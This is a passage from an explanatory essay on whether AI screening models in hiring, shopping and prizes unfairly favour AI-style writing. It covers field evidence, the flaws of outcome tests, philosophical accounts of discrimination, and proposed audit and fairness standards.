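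Among applicants who used the platform's tool, the most impressive proposals tended to come from those who had spent the least time on them. An employer who took polish as a sign of care would expect the opposite. Among proposals written without the tool, those that took more time still tended to score higher, though some of these applicants may have used ChatGPT elsewhere.

### Who loses when the signal goes

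To estimate the effect on workers, Galdin and Silbert built a mathematical model of the pre-ChatGPT market and simulated the same market without informative proposals. In the simulation, employers hired workers from the top fifth of ability 19% less often and workers from the bottom fifth 14% more often. Wages fell by 5%.

In the model, the score has a correlation of 0.55 with ability, which corresponds to an r of about 0.3 in Phelps's formula for combining a test result with a group average. So even before ChatGPT, a proposal was a fairly noisy test. It mattered because reputation on the platform and the other facts employers could see explained only about 3% of the variation in ability.

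Employers in the simulation ended up less than 1% better off, because lower wages made up for weaker workers. The able workers lost out, since they also tended to need higher pay and so couldn't compete by accepting lower wages. An employer in this position has little reason to object to losing the signal.

The 19% is an estimate of what would happen if written applications conveyed nothing, which was not yet the case for employers on Freelancer.com. Pagan and colleagues nevertheless describe it as a result of widespread AI use. They also cite a later study by Wiles and Horton, in which giving generative AI to both employers and workers produced more applications but no better matches.

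This contradicts the earlier experiment less directly than it seems to. On Freelancer.com, before ChatGPT, employers clearly valued the part of the score that measured tailoring, but not the part that covered English, tone, skills and experience. The 2021 tool corrected people's English, but they still decided what to say. Correct English can make an applicant easier to understand, and a tailored proposal can show that the applicant made an effort. A language model that does all the writing affects both. It is still a little puzzling that clear English helped newcomers on one platform and seemed to count for so little on the other.

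### A belief that may be out of date

In the cover-letter study by Pagan and colleagues, machine evaluators most rewarded similarity to the job advertisement, which is very close to the feature that lost its value on Freelancer.com. Rewarding this similarity would have been sensible in 2021. If the feature lost its value elsewhere too, a model trained on older text could have learned an association that no longer holds. No one has shown that the preference arose this way.

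Human employers' preference for higher-scoring proposals weakened fairly quickly. Before ChatGPT, a proposal that scored three points higher had a 30% to 40% better chance of winning the job. The advantage began to shrink after ChatGPT's release and fell to about 10% after the platform introduced its own tool. Employers could see how their hires turned out and how many polished proposals they were getting. A screening model that reads one application at a time lacks this information unless someone provides it.

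However, tailoring isn't the same as AI style, since both people and models can write either tailored or generic letters. To find out whether a machine evaluator overrates applicants whose letters are in AI style, researchers would have to compare its ratings with how those applicants perform.

### The outcome test and its flaw

Economists test for such bias by comparing how barely accepted members of two groups later perform, a method called the outcome test. If a company holds everyone to the same standard, barely accepted applicants with AI-style writing should do as well in the job as other barely accepted applicants, but they should do worse if the company lowers its standard for them.

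Comparing the average success rates of everyone accepted is easier than identifying who was barely accepted, but it can suggest favouritism where there is none. Suppose a company correctly estimates each applicant's chance of succeeding in the job and accepts anyone with a chance of at least 0.5. Applicants who write unaided have a chance of either 0.9 or 0.3, and AI-style applicants have a chance of either 0.6 or 0.4. The company accepts only those with a chance of 0.9 or 0.6. Its AI-style hires succeed 60% of the time and its other hires 90% of the time, which looks like strong favouritism towards AI style even though the company applied the same threshold to everyone.

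This flaw is a particular danger with AI-style text. If language models make good and bad applicants sound alike, a careful evaluator will give AI-style applicants similar estimates, like the 0.6 and 0.4 in the example, while the best of the other applicants will stand out more. Comparing averages would then tend to find a bias towards AI style even where none existed.

The same comparison can also miss a real bias. With the two groups reversed, half the AI-style applicants have a 0.9 chance of success and half have a 0.3 chance, while the others are split evenly between 0.6 and 0.4. If the company accepts every AI-style applicant but requires at least a 0.5 chance from the rest, hires from both groups succeed 60% of the time, so the comparison shows no difference. Yet the company has accepted people with a 0.3 chance and rejected people with a 0.4 chance because of how their applications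 sounded.

Many machine evaluators give each applicant a numerical score, which makes the test easier to run properly because a researcher can look only at people who scored just above the cutoff. In the earlier example, the evaluator gave AI-style text 7 extra points when only 0.8 were justified, so at any given score, its AI-style applicants would be 6.2 points worse on average than the others. A researcher could detect that shortfall with the test, but couldn't tell that 3 points of it came from taste and 3.2 from a false belief.

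### What data the test would need

A researcher first needs a record of which applicants used a language model. Guessing from the text isn't good enough, because some people write in an AI-like style unaided and others disguise a model's work. The researcher also needs the evaluator's score for every applicant, the cutoff score, and a measure of later job performance from someone who hasn't seen the application.

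Recruiters' choices among the applicants who pass the screen can also hide the evaluator's error. Recruiters may hire an AI-style applicant only after an especially good interview, so the AI-style hires do well even though the evaluator overrated AI-style applicants as a group. An employer could avoid this by giving the same work test to everyone near the cutoff, including some people just below it.

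The sample needed is manageable for a large employer but not for a small one. To have an 80% chance of detecting a difference between success rates of 60% and 50%, a researcher would need about 390 people in each group near the cutoff. Detecting a difference between 60% and 55% would take about 1,500 per group.

Galdin and Silbert's data are probably the closest to what the test requires, since they record use of the platform's writing tool, who won each job and how the job went. But people made the hiring decisions, without a score or a cutoff. The comparison group also includes anyone who used ChatGPT outside the platform, and users of the built-in tool had paid for a subscription, so they may differ from other applicants. About a fifth of the later applications with a usable time measurement were written with the tool. If its users were hired in proportion to their applications, the sample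 of 1,659 hires would contain roughly 340 of them, few of whom would be borderline cases. A researcher could still use these data to check whether people who applied with the tool did better or worse work than others with similar reputations and prices, which would be a direct but rough test of whether AI authorship predicts anything about the applicant.

Employers can collect outcomes on the necessary scale. Chicago Booth Review's *Does AI Beat Humans at Recruiting?* (2026) reports a study by Brian Jabarian and Luca Henkel of 70,000 applicants for customer-service jobs. The researchers randomly assigned applicants to an interview with a person, an interview with an AI voice agent, or a choice between them. They tracked who received an offer, who started work and who was still there after 30 days. Applicants interviewed by the AI were 17% more likely to be in the job after 30 days. Human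 recruiters made all the hiring decisions, and the study tested spoken interviews, so it doesn't show how a model treats written applications.

Its design would suit the question about style, though. Random assignment gives each screening method a similar pool of applicants, so researchers can count the successful hires from each whole pool instead of comparing accepted members of two different groups. An employer could randomly choose half its applications, have a model rewrite them all in the same style without changing the facts, and then send both halves to a screening model. If the rewritten half produced more good hires, the original styles had been misleading the evaluator, whereas fewer good hires would mean the styles had contained useful information. Staying for 30 days would be a rather crude measure of a good hire, and ratings of the work would be better.

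### Tests of two recruitment platforms

Evidence about the screening software that employers buy is much more limited. The campaign group Privacy International tested two products, Manatal and Talenteria, in January and February 2026. It reported in *Humanless Resources?* (July 2026) that both gave higher scores to generic CVs written by ChatGPT than to CVs written by people.

The group created ten identical advertisements for a technologist job and ten invented candidates with the same human-written CV. It sent one candidate to each advertisement, then sent all ten to a single advertisement. It repeated both tests for a legal officer job. To test AI-written CVs, it repeated the one-to-one applications with a CV that ChatGPT had produced from the wording of the job description.

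Unlike the human version, the ChatGPT version didn't name the candidate's past employers or university. Most recruiters would notice this at once. The omission also makes it unlikely that the ChatGPT version scored higher because it gave more information, a possible explanation in the résumé experiments.

But the test can't separate a preference for AI style from a preference for the advertisement's own words. Privacy International called the ChatGPT version the "Jargon CV" because it reused those words. A person who copied phrases from the advertisement might have received the same high score, and a CV that ChatGPT wrote without the advertisement might not have. Comparing CVs written by a person and by ChatGPT, each with and without the advertisement's phrases, would have shown which mattered.

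The test also used only one human-written CV for each job, and a different one might have beaten ChatGPT's. Submitting ten copies of the same CV shows how much the scores vary between attempts, but it doesn't add examples of human writing. The candidates were invented, so there is no later job performance to compare with the scores. The results cover only two products at one time, and Manatal says its AI features are still in beta and may change. Talenteria says on its website that it uses ChatGPT for initial screening, so it may favor ChatGPT's own writing, but the test included no CVs by other models for comparison.

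The finding that identical CVs received different scores is more reliable, because it doesn't depend on how good the CVs were. On Talenteria, the differences were large enough to make the difference between an interview and a rejection. This inconsistency makes any systematic preference harder to measure, and it is a serious fault even if the software has no preference for AI style.

Employers have begun to report the problem, but so far only anecdotally. Clark's (2026) October column in the Financial Times, *What if the HR department's AI prefers resumes written by AI?*, warns that such a bias would add a new danger to the "hiring arms race" between applicants and employers. The Irish Times, which also ran the column, introduced it by calling one law firm's experience "revealing". One firm's experience is a good reason to check a screening tool, but it can't show how common the preference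 is or whether the applicants it favours would make worse lawyers.

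## Moral arguments about when the preference is unjust

Suppose an employer ran a proper outcome test and found that applicants with AI-style letters did slightly better work, as its screening model had predicted. An economist would call the model's preference accurate statistical discrimination. A rejected applicant who wrote a plain letter but would have been excellent at the job could still ask whether the decision was fair. Philosophers disagree about what makes discrimination wrong, but few of their answers depend on whether the evaluator's beliefs were true.

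### Accurate beliefs and harmless tastes

An employer can act on an accurate belief and still do wrong. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry *Discrimination* gives the example of a restaurant owner whose racist customers would stay away if the owner hired staff of a certain race. The owner is right that hiring them would reduce profits, but refusing to hire someone for that reason still seems discriminatory.

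Eidelson (2021), in *Patterned Inequality, Compounding Injustice, and Algorithmic Prediction*, imagines an all-knowing employer who always picks the people who would do the job best. In an unequal society, those people might be disproportionately white and male. Eidelson thinks this disparity alone would be a serious objection to hiring this way, because inequality that follows race or sex does damage that other inequality doesn't. For example, it can lead to the self-fulfilling beliefs that Arrow described.

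A taste can be morally trivial. The employers who paid tea drinkers slightly more in the experiment by Bohren and colleagues hardly wronged the coffee drinkers. The same is true of a shopping assistant that picks the AI-style one of two listings for the same kettle from the same seller, only because it prefers the style. The buyer gets the same kettle and the seller makes the sale either way. Someone loses only if the listings come from competing sellers.

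Knowing whether a preference comes from taste or belief helps an employer choose better applicants, but the employer can't tell from this whether it has wronged the applicants it rejected.

### A narrow definition of discrimination

Laurito and colleagues define discrimination narrowly, as any pattern of choices that has real consequences and follows the candidates' identity but nothing else relevant to the choice. They acknowledge that other writers discuss more complicated kinds.

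A shopping assistant that prefers one seller's kettle because its listing is written in an AI style fits the definition, provided that the style is not evidence about the kettle. The judge of a writing prize usually doesn't fit it, because good prose is relevant to the prize, but would if they scored AI-style stories higher than their quality deserves. With a résumé summary, the answer depends on how much an evaluator can learn about the applicant from the style.

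As a moral test, the definition is both too narrow and too broad. It excludes the restaurant owner, whose choices follow race but also something relevant to profit. It also covers an employer who hires only relatives, which is unfair to better applicants but which, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out, most people would distinguish from discrimination. The definition is well suited to the study's purpose of finding faulty evaluators, but it doesn't establish whether a faulty evaluator wrongs anyone.

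### Whether a machine can show disrespect

Eidelson argues that some discrimination is wrong in itself because it shows disrespect for the people it disfavours. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains that the disrespect lies in how someone deliberates. A respectful employer tries to find out what is at stake for other people and gives their interests equal weight unless there is a good reason not to. An employer who fires a woman for being a woman discounts her interests for no good reason, even if the employer doesn't hate women or believe they are inferior.

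This account requires a decision-maker that can weigh people's interests. Eidelson observes that predictive algorithms have no attitudes towards the people they assess. If that is also true of language models, a screening model can't disrespect anyone, however lopsided its choices are, but the people who use it can. An employer that learns its model rejects good applicants because they write plainly, and keeps using it because replacing it would be a nuisance, gives the applicants' interests too little weight. An employer that tested the same model carefully and found no problem has shown no disrespect.

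How much consideration people owe also varies. Organisers of a writing prize have invited entrants to spend months on a story, so they should judge it with some care. A shopper who wants a kettle has hardly any duty to consider every kettle seller's interests, and a seller with a complaint would do better to take it to the company that runs the shopping assistant.

This account can apply to people who write without AI even if they don't form a special kind of group. According to an earlier version of the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry, Eidelson has challenged the usual requirement that discrimination involve a socially important group.

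A difficulty with the account is that it implies only the careless employer has wronged anyone, even though that employer's rejected applicants are no worse off than the careful employer's. Some philosophers reply that a bad attitude makes a person blameworthy without making the act wrong. T. M. Scanlon holds this view about most acts but makes an exception for discrimination.

Applicants may also complain that the employer didn't judge them as individuals. No employer can judge applicants without generalising, because even an exam result is useful only if people with good results generally do better. Eidelson (2013), in *Treating People as Individuals*, accepts that evaluators may generalise and interprets the demand as one for a kind of respect connected with people's autonomy. On this view, an employer should at least consider what applicants have done with their lives when it has that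 information. An employer does badly by this standard if it uses a screening model that has someone's full work history but decides by the style of the opening paragraph.

Anyone can complain of not being treated as an individual, whatever group they belong to. The complaint has particular force for someone who wrote a résumé summary unaided, because a person's own writing reveals more about them than a model's does, and an evaluator that prefers AI-style text favors the summary that reveals less. In a writing prize, reading an entry closely already treats the writer as an individual. The complaint hardly applies when a shopper is choosing a kettle, since the shopper is judging the product and not the seller.

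Deborah Hellman's account is based on what a decision expresses, so it doesn't require the evaluator to have attitudes. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Hellman thinks that treating people differently is wrong when it demeans them. Treatment demeans people when it conveys, given history and convention, that they have a lower moral status, and it comes from someone with power over them. Firing a woman because of her sex demeans her, but firing someone because of the number of syllables in their surname doesn't, even though they lose just as much money.

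Rejecting someone for plain prose is more like the surname case, because people who write unaided haven't historically been despised or excluded. If anything, the stigma is now on AI, since evaluators in the experiments with author labels usually marked text down when told that a machine had written it. Losing a prize or a kettle sale doesn't demean anyone either. The verdict changes if the evaluator is reacting to dialect, as in the experiments with African American English, because employers and schools have long treated that dialect as a mark of inferiority.

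The social meaning of an automated rejection can also be unclear when neither the employer nor the applicant knows the reason for it. Critics of Hellman's account doubt that social meaning matters apart from harm or bad intentions. They imagine a tourist who unknowingly uses a foreign slur and hurts nobody. The tourist doesn't seem to have done wrong. An unexplained rejection does hurt the applicant, but that harm may be what makes it wrong, rather than its social meaning.

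### Whether unaided writers are the right kind of group

Kasper Lippert-Rasmussen's account is based on harm, which a machine can cause without having attitudes. But it covers only socially salient groups, meaning those whose membership affects how people deal with each other in many areas of life. Race, sex and religion qualify, while toenail length, an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, typically doesn't. Harm to people who are already badly off counts for more.

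People who write unaided probably aren't a salient group today. They include professors who dislike chatbots and cleaners who don't own a computer. They don't live in the same places or share a reputation, and strangers usually can't tell who they are. They could become a salient group if machine evaluators in hiring, shopping, education and publishing all favoured AI-style text. Writing unaided would then affect a person's prospects in many areas, although it might not affect how other people treated them.

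If unaided writers aren't a salient group, a preference against them isn't group discrimination in Lippert-Rasmussen's sense, but the harm is just as real and may be wrong for another reason. *Differences that make a difference*, an article on profiling by computers, treats discrimination as a social practice, guided by rules, that imposes unreasonable burdens on people. This account doesn't depend on a list of special traits. By its standard, losing one kettle sale or one writing prize is a small burden, but losing most of one's sales or job applications for the same poor reason is a large one.

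Unaided writers may also belong to other groups that clearly do qualify. Laurito and colleagues suggest that the bias might be strongest against people with the least access to good models. If a preference for AI-style text mainly disadvantages speakers of a dialect or people who learned English late, it could be indirect discrimination, in which a rule that doesn't mention a group still harms its members more than other people. Eidelson's objection to patterned inequality would also apply, even if the evaluator's predictions were accurate.

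One objection to harm-based accounts is that a single employer adds almost nothing to a group's disadvantage, so it is hard to hold that employer responsible for it. This objection is much weaker for a company whose model screens applicants for thousands of employers, because that company may add substantially to the disadvantage.

Another of Hellman's arguments concerns an individual's history. As Eidelson describes it, a person who has suffered an injustice suffers a further wrong if somebody uses its effects as a reason to make them worse off. Suppose a woman writes clumsy English because her city neglected the schools in its poor districts, including hers. An employer whose model rejects her for her writing adds to that injustice. She has this complaint whether or not people like her form a salient group, but a professor who simply dislikes chatbots does not have it.

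Eidelson prefers to look forward and ask whether today's decisions will deepen inequality between groups. If someone suffered an unusual injustice unrelated to race, sex or any similar trait, Hellman's argument would support that person's complaint, while Eidelson's would not.

None of these accounts fits machine evaluators perfectly. In *Wrongful Discrimination*, Lippert-Rasmussen (2025) concludes that accounts based on harm, disrespect and unequal social relations all explain algorithmic discrimination less well than they explain ordinary cases, and is pessimistic about finding a single account that covers everything.

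### The freedom to write in one's own words

According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Sophia Moreau argues that discrimination can fail to treat people as equals in three ways. It can keep their group in a lower social position, which Moreau calls subordination. It can deny them something they need to take part in society as equals, or it can deny them "deliberative freedom".

Moreau, in *The Relevance of Deliberative Freedom*, defines deliberative freedom as the freedom to make decisions about one's life without having to treat a personal trait, or other people's assumptions about it, as a disadvantage, and without having the trait constantly in view. One of Moreau's examples is a couple whose local baker in Colorado refused to make their wedding cake because they were both men. Another bakery gave them a beautiful cake for free, but this didn't settle their complaint. Moreau's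 reason is that the refusal had forced them to think about their sexuality, and other people's views of it, while they planned their wedding.

Someone who writes unaided could lose a little of this freedom, because they would have to wonder before every application whether their own writing style would count against them. People who don't know about the preference won't have this worry, but they still lose opportunities, which also limits their freedom in Moreau's sense because it includes being able to do what one decides to do.

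However, nobody has a right to complete deliberative freedom. Moreau mentions a religious pilgrim who can't expect others to pay for the journey. Much depends on whether a burden comes from a person's own choices or from other people's assumptions about who they are. Moreau also considers how central the affected choice is to the person's life, whether most other people bear the same burden, and what is at stake for everyone else.

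For a kettle seller, paying for a better listing is an ordinary business cost, like paying for good photographs. A novelist has a stronger claim in one respect, because writing in their own voice may be central to their life, but they can enter other prizes or none. A job matters more to most people than a prize, although few care deeply about the wording of their résumé summary.

The strongest case for calling the preference unjust is a person who has a serious conscientious objection to language models and can't find work without using one. Moreau discusses a Muslim employee whose employer requires work during prayer times, and suggests that forcing someone to choose between their job and their religion fails to respect their capacity to run their own life. An objection to language models could matter as much to a person as a religion, though it might not.

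The part of Moreau's account about deliberative freedom applies even without a hostile evaluator, since rules that never mention a trait can also take away people's freedom. It is less clear whether it applies only to certain kinds of groups. Unaided writers don't have a lower position in society, so they can't claim to be subordinated. Critics argue that a trait is always on someone's mind only if it causes them trouble in many areas of life, which would make deliberative freedom depend on subordination. They have a point, because people would hardly think about a single screening model that prefers AI-style text, but they might if most hiring systems had the same preference.

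### The gate tax

Laurito and colleagues worry that companies and institutions will routinely use models to sort applications and sales pitches. To get a fair hearing, people would then need a good model to write for them. The "gate tax" is the price of that help. Those who can't afford the help, or lack the knowledge or contacts to get it, would fall further behind, which would widen the digital divide.

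Laurito and colleagues argue that the tax also harms the people who pay it, because they spend money only to avoid a fault in the evaluator. Suppose 100 people apply for a job and each pays $20 for a month's use of the best model. If the model-written summaries raise everyone's score by the same amount, the ranking stays the same and the employer hires the same person. The applicants have spent $2,000 between them and gained nothing. Laurito and colleagues call this kind of spending an irrational distortion of the economy.

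If the model also makes a summary clearer or saves the applicant an hour of work, part of the $20 pays for that help, and only the rest is a tax in this sense.

The tax may be small in money at present, since many chatbots have a free version. But a better model can help, as GPT-4 did compared with GPT-3.5 in the shopping study. The tax is probably heaviest where the evaluator sees little besides the text, since the choice of writing model mattered much less in the cover-letter study once evaluators also had the résumé.

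People also have to find out that the preference exists, learn to get a good draft from a model, and check the draft for false claims. They may feel they have to hide the model's help, because text labeled as AI-written is usually penalized. All of this is easier for someone whose friends or college can give advice.

Laurito and colleagues also describe a more speculative future in which AI agents do business for themselves and the best models aren't for sale. Outsiders then couldn't pay to avoid the bias, and the agents might gradually stop dealing with people. This scenario depends on large changes in who controls money and models, so it is a much weaker reason to worry about today's hiring software.

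In either future, small losses could add up. Someone who misses out on work has less money for training or for the next round of applications, which is another way a false belief about unaided writers could become true.

### One rule for many employers

The philosophers Kathleen Creel and Deborah Hellman have studied what happens when many employers rely on the same arbitrary rule, meaning one that doesn't serve the employer's own goals. They argue, for example, that a manager who interviews only people who enjoy puns doesn't wrong the other applicants. The manager may end up with worse staff, but employers don't owe it to applicants to run their businesses well.

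They make exceptions for rules based on traits such as race and, at least in some cases, for employers who announced other criteria that applicants relied on. The second exception applies to the writing prize. If the organisers promise to reward originality but their model rewards AI-style prose for its own sake, they have broken their word to the entrants, and we can explain why that is wrong without a theory of discrimination.

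The situation is different when one system makes decisions for a thousand managers. If each manager had a different quirk, an applicant who failed with one could succeed with another, but the system's quirk affects the applicant's chances with all of them. Suppose four employers each reject half their applicants. If their decisions are independent, about 6% of people who apply to all four are rejected by all of them. If all four use the same rule and see the same information, the figure is 50%.

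Creel and Hellman argue that shutting someone out of most jobs or loans limits that person's life so much that it requires a justification, which an arbitrary rule lacks. Even a rule that helps employers may be unjustified if it does enough harm. This argument doesn't depend on the evaluator's attitudes or require the victims to form a group, so it would apply to a single person whom every system misjudged. It is much weaker when little is at stake, as with a prize, but a seller whose kettle no shopping assistant recommends could lose a livelihood.

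Buying from different vendors may not solve the problem. Creel and Hellman point out that separate systems trained on similar data often make similar mistakes, and in the shopping study, models from several companies shared a preference for model-written listings. Choosing at random between equally good systems, as Creel and Hellman suggest employers do, would also do little about a preference that all the systems have.

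Stanford HAI's *AI Hiring Tools Can Yield Racial Bias and Systemic Rejection* describes some evidence of repeated rejection in practice, from a 2026 study of 3.4 million people who sent 4 million applications to about 150 employers. All the employers used screening algorithms from one vendor, which HR Dive identifies as Pymetrics. HR Dive reports that 10% of candidates who sent at least four applications faced systemic rejection, meaning that the algorithms recommended against them for every job they applied for, and that this rate was significantly above the baseline.

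This shows that people judged by a shared system can get the same answer repeatedly, but not that the answer is arbitrary. An accurate system would also give someone with few qualifications a negative recommendation everywhere. Applicants in the study sent only about 1.2 applications each on average, so the 10% figure describes a small minority of them. The algorithms only advised employers, who made the final decisions.

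The study measured racial disparities and didn't examine AI-style text. About 26% of applications from Black candidates and 15% from Asian candidates went to jobs where the algorithm recommended their group at less than 80% of the rate of the most-recommended group. When the researchers pooled all the jobs, this disparity disappeared. Stanford HAI explains that a tool might often recommend Black applicants for warehouse jobs and rarely for finance jobs, and the average would hide both patterns. Pooling could also hide a preference for AI-style text if that preference varied between jobs.

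Applicants to large companies may find a shared system hard to avoid. Fortune (2026), citing the same study, reports that more than 60% of the Fortune 100 companies used algorithms from another vendor, HireVue, in May 2023. These companies may not all have used the same model or settings, so the figure indicates only roughly how often their decisions would coincide.

### The case for the preference

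Defenders of the preference can argue that it rewards something applicants have worked for. CCC's *Algorithmic and Economic Perspectives on Fairness* (2019), a workshop report by computer scientists and economists, sets out the principle that inequalities are unacceptable when they come from circumstances beyond people's control but may be acceptable when they come from people's own effort. The report concedes that the two are hard to separate, because circumstances such as wealth affect how much effort people make.

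Using a language model well is a valuable skill in many office jobs and takes some effort to learn, so an employer may reasonably look for it. But AI-style text is poor evidence of the skill. A person can produce that style by accepting a model's first draft, and an expert may edit the draft enough to remove the style entirely. On Freelancer.com, the polish of proposals written with the built-in tool did not indicate effort either.

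An employer who wants applicants who can write well with an AI model could give them all the same model and a short task. That would help people who can't afford a good model at home, and people who prefer to write their own applications but are willing to use a model at work. The skill is irrelevant to most chefs' work, and a seller's skill with a model doesn't help a shopper judge a kettle. Whether it should count in a writing prize depends on the prize's rules.

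Nearly anyone can adopt the style, which is an important difference from race. A person who could remove a disadvantage in five minutes without giving anything up has a weaker complaint than someone who can never remove it. But the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that people can also choose their religious beliefs and whether to marry, and an employer can still discriminate on those grounds. Whether it is reasonable to expect someone to change seems more important.

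Using a model to rewrite a résumé is hard for some people. They may have a poor internet connection, or too little English to notice when the model has changed their meaning. Others could use a model easily but have good reasons not to. Some worry about making false claims, which is sensible because Pappalardo found many unsupported sentences in model-rewritten résumés. Others don't want to tell a technology company about the illness that explains a gap in their career. Someone who just finds chatbots irritating has a much weaker claim to be treated unfairly by the preference.

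The preference would be most clearly unjust if a school forbade AI help but graded essays with a machine evaluator that favours AI-style writing. A student who followed the rule would lose marks to classmates who broke it, and could not reasonably be expected to adopt the AI style too.

The best argument for the preference is that good presentation helps the reader. A clear application saves time and prevents misunderstandings. Wiles and colleagues also found that correcting jobseekers' writing got more of them hired. Employers can therefore reasonably prefer clear writing, but this gives them no reason to favour AI-style text over equally clear human writing. People can meet a standard of clarity without giving up their reasons for writing unaided.

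Unequal access is a reason to allow AI help as well as a reason not to prefer AI-style text. People with money have long been able to pay a professional to write their résumés, and a free chatbot now offers something similar to applicants who had a poor education or are still learning English. An employer who responded to the bias by penalising AI-style text could hurt these applicants. It would be fairer to ignore the style and count clear writing only as far as the job or the reader requires it.

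## Standards proposed for AI gatekeepers

Employers and regulators need rules they can check, even if philosophers never agree on why a preference for AI-style text is wrong. Researchers and lawmakers have proposed several, some limiting what the evaluator may choose and others covering how an employer sets it up or what applicants can find out and demand.

### Limits on the evaluator's choices

Laurito and colleagues treat human choices as an upper limit, which suggests that, given matched pairs, a machine evaluator should pick the AI-style text no more often than people who don't know who wrote each text. This rule permits a preference that human readers share, but forbids the models' strong preference for product listings that people mostly rejected. Applying it requires more judges than the shopping study had. If individual judges' rates have a standard deviation of 15 percentage points,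 an employer needs nearly 40 judges to estimate the average to within 5 points. The rule fails where people share the machine's bias or miss real quality, and it must specify who the judges are, since experts and customers may set different limits.

Xu and colleagues prefer equal opportunity, which means selecting equally good submissions at equal rates. This standard sets no limit on how often AI-style applications win, provided they are better. However, it is hard to know which submissions are equally good. *Measuring Validity in LLM-based Resume Screening* notes that few studies have measured whether models' hiring decisions are valid. Using invented candidates of known merit, as Chen and Xiao did, is probably the most practical solution. The standard must also specify whether "good" refers to the applicant or the summary. Xu and colleagues compared the quality of the summaries, so an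 evaluator could meet their version of the standard and still reject an excellent nurse with a dull summary.

Stability is easier to test, because nobody has to know who the best candidate is. An auditor changes the wording of an application but not its facts, and checks whether the decision changes. *Small Changes, Large Consequences* (2025) uses the same method with demographic details in two steps of hiring software, after interviews with companies that use such software. The researchers count an "invariance violation" when changing these details alters a model's summary of a résumé, and an "exclusion" when the change removes the résumé from search results. The same counts would work for changes in writing style.

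However, stability is not enough, because an evaluator that gave every applicant the same score would be perfectly stable. *Can AI Judge You?* (2026) therefore also tests whether the evaluator responds to job-relevant qualifications. It audits four models on 210 résumés and 14 job descriptions, collecting verdicts in six formats, including yes-or-no decisions, scores, pairwise choices and rankings. In pairwise choices, the order of the résumés significantly affected which one a model picked. A model that passes in one format may fail in another, so an auditor should test the format the employer uses. Stability is also the wrong standard for jobs where wording matters, such as copywriting.

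The remaining rule of this kind would let a style affect decisions only as far as data show that it predicts performance. Laurito and colleagues call their presumption against style "defeasible", which leaves room for such proof, and US regulators have long asked for something similar when a hiring test disadvantages a protected group. In the earlier example, the evaluator gave AI-style text 7 extra points when the true averages justified 0.8, so the rule would allow only 0.8. It would still permit accurate statistical discrimination. But the proof can go out of date, as happened with tailored proposals on Freelancer.com, so an employer would have to repeat the study regularly.

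### Instructions and panels

Xu and colleagues also propose telling the evaluator to ignore whether a person or a model wrote the text. An auditor can confirm from the prompt that this instruction was given, but not that it works. GPT-4o still strongly favoured its own summaries after receiving it. *Auditing the Use of Language Models to Guide Hiring Decisions* (Gaebler, Goel and colleagues, 2024) reports a similar result for GPT-3.5, whose scores still differed by race and gender after it was told to follow official US guidance against discrimination.

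Their other proposal is to have a panel of models vote. A rule for employers based on this proposal could bar any single model from rejecting an applicant and require the panel to include models from different developers. Such a panel protects against self-preference, but not against a preference for AI-style text that all its models share. The employer should also have to show that the panel still picks the better candidates.

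### Disclosure and human review

Disclosure rules require employers to tell applicants that AI will screen them. New York City requires at least ten business days' notice, according to N'dure's *NYC Local Law 144*. The EU's AI Act will require employers to inform applicants when a high-risk system helps make decisions about them, as set out in the European Commission's *Article 26*.

These rules forbid secret screening but permit any preference, however arbitrary, that comes with a notice. They could even widen the gap between applicants, because only those who understand what the notice implies will know to spend the ten days having a model rewrite their résumés. A more useful notice would include test results showing how the evaluator treated human and AI-style versions of the same application.

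A right to human review could require someone to read the whole application and decide again without seeing the machine's score. EU law offers part of this. The GDPR, its data-protection law, generally lets people obtain human intervention when a fully automated decision significantly affects them. The AI Act, as quoted on the European Commission's *Article 86* page, adds a right to "clear and meaningful explanations" of the system's role and the main elements of the decision, but not a right to a new decision.

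Reviewing rejections on request is practical if few applicants ask. A company that rejects 9,900 of 10,000 applicants and spends ten minutes on each review would need about 83 hours if 5% of those rejected asked, and 1,650 hours if all of them did. But applicants who don't suspect a problem won't ask, and an explanation of the rejection may not reveal one. The reviewer may also share the machine's preference for AI-style text.

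### Changing the contest instead of the judge

An employer could leave the evaluator's preference alone and make it affect all applicants equally, for example by giving them the same writing tool. This removes differences in access to good models but not in skill, and people who object to using a model are still at a disadvantage. It may also make applications less informative, as happened when such tools spread on Freelancer.com. Xu and colleagues warn of a "lock-in" effect, in which the styles that dominant models favour become entrenched among applicants. A common tool would probably speed this up.

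Another way is to have the same model rewrite every submission and show the evaluator only the rewritten versions. Applicants then don't need to use a model themselves. But the rewrite can't include a university degree that an applicant forgot to mention or left out, and it may add a mistake that the applicant never sees.

*Two Tickets are Better than One* (Cohen, Hsieh and colleagues, 2025) presents a variation in which the employer has a model rewrite each résumé, scores both the original and the rewrite, and uses the higher score. Every applicant gets two chances, or "tickets", to reach the cutoff.

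The idea came partly from a test of 50 résumés from people in the right occupation for a job and 50 from people in a different occupation. After strong models such as GPT-4o rewrote the second group's résumés for a product manager job, those résumés scored about as well as the first group's originals. Cheaper models helped much less. Rewriting a résumé a second time with the same model changed little, which suggested that an employer's rewrite would mostly help people who hadn't already used a good model.

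Suppose that two equally qualified applicants both have résumés that score just below the cutoff. One has a strong model that lifts the résumé above the cutoff 60% of the time, and the other has a weak model that does so 20% of the time. The employer's model succeeds 50% of the time. With the second ticket, the first applicant fails only if both rewrites fail, so their chance of passing is 1 − 0.4 × 0.5 = 80%. The other's is 1 − 0.8 × 0.5 = 60%. The gap between them falls from 40 points to 20. In general:

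gap with two tickets = gap with one ticket × chance that the employer's rewrite fails

Cohen and colleagues prove that under their assumptions the second ticket never widens the gap and never lowers the share of qualified people who pass. The assumptions are fairly strong:

- The two groups are equally qualified, and their original résumés are equally good.
- A rewrite replaces the style but keeps the qualifications, and the employer's rewrite does equally well whichever version it starts from.
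- Applicants know which of their own versions will score higher, and submit that one.
- The employer sets the cutoff high enough to exclude every unqualified applicant, and adding the second ticket doesn't require a higher one.

Cohen and colleagues advise employers to choose the strongest model that is still weaker than the best one applicants use. An employer whose model is no better than the applicants' best can keep the same cutoff, but a better model might lift unqualified applicants over it. This advice is hard to follow without knowing which models applicants use.

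They also prove that the gap shrinks towards zero as the number of rewrites grows. This proof requires the employer's model to be *at least* as good as the applicants' best, so both guarantees apply together only if the two models are equally good. Extra rewrites are risky if the cutoff is imperfect. An unqualified applicant with a 5% chance of passing on each independent try would have a 64% chance of passing at least once in 20 tries.

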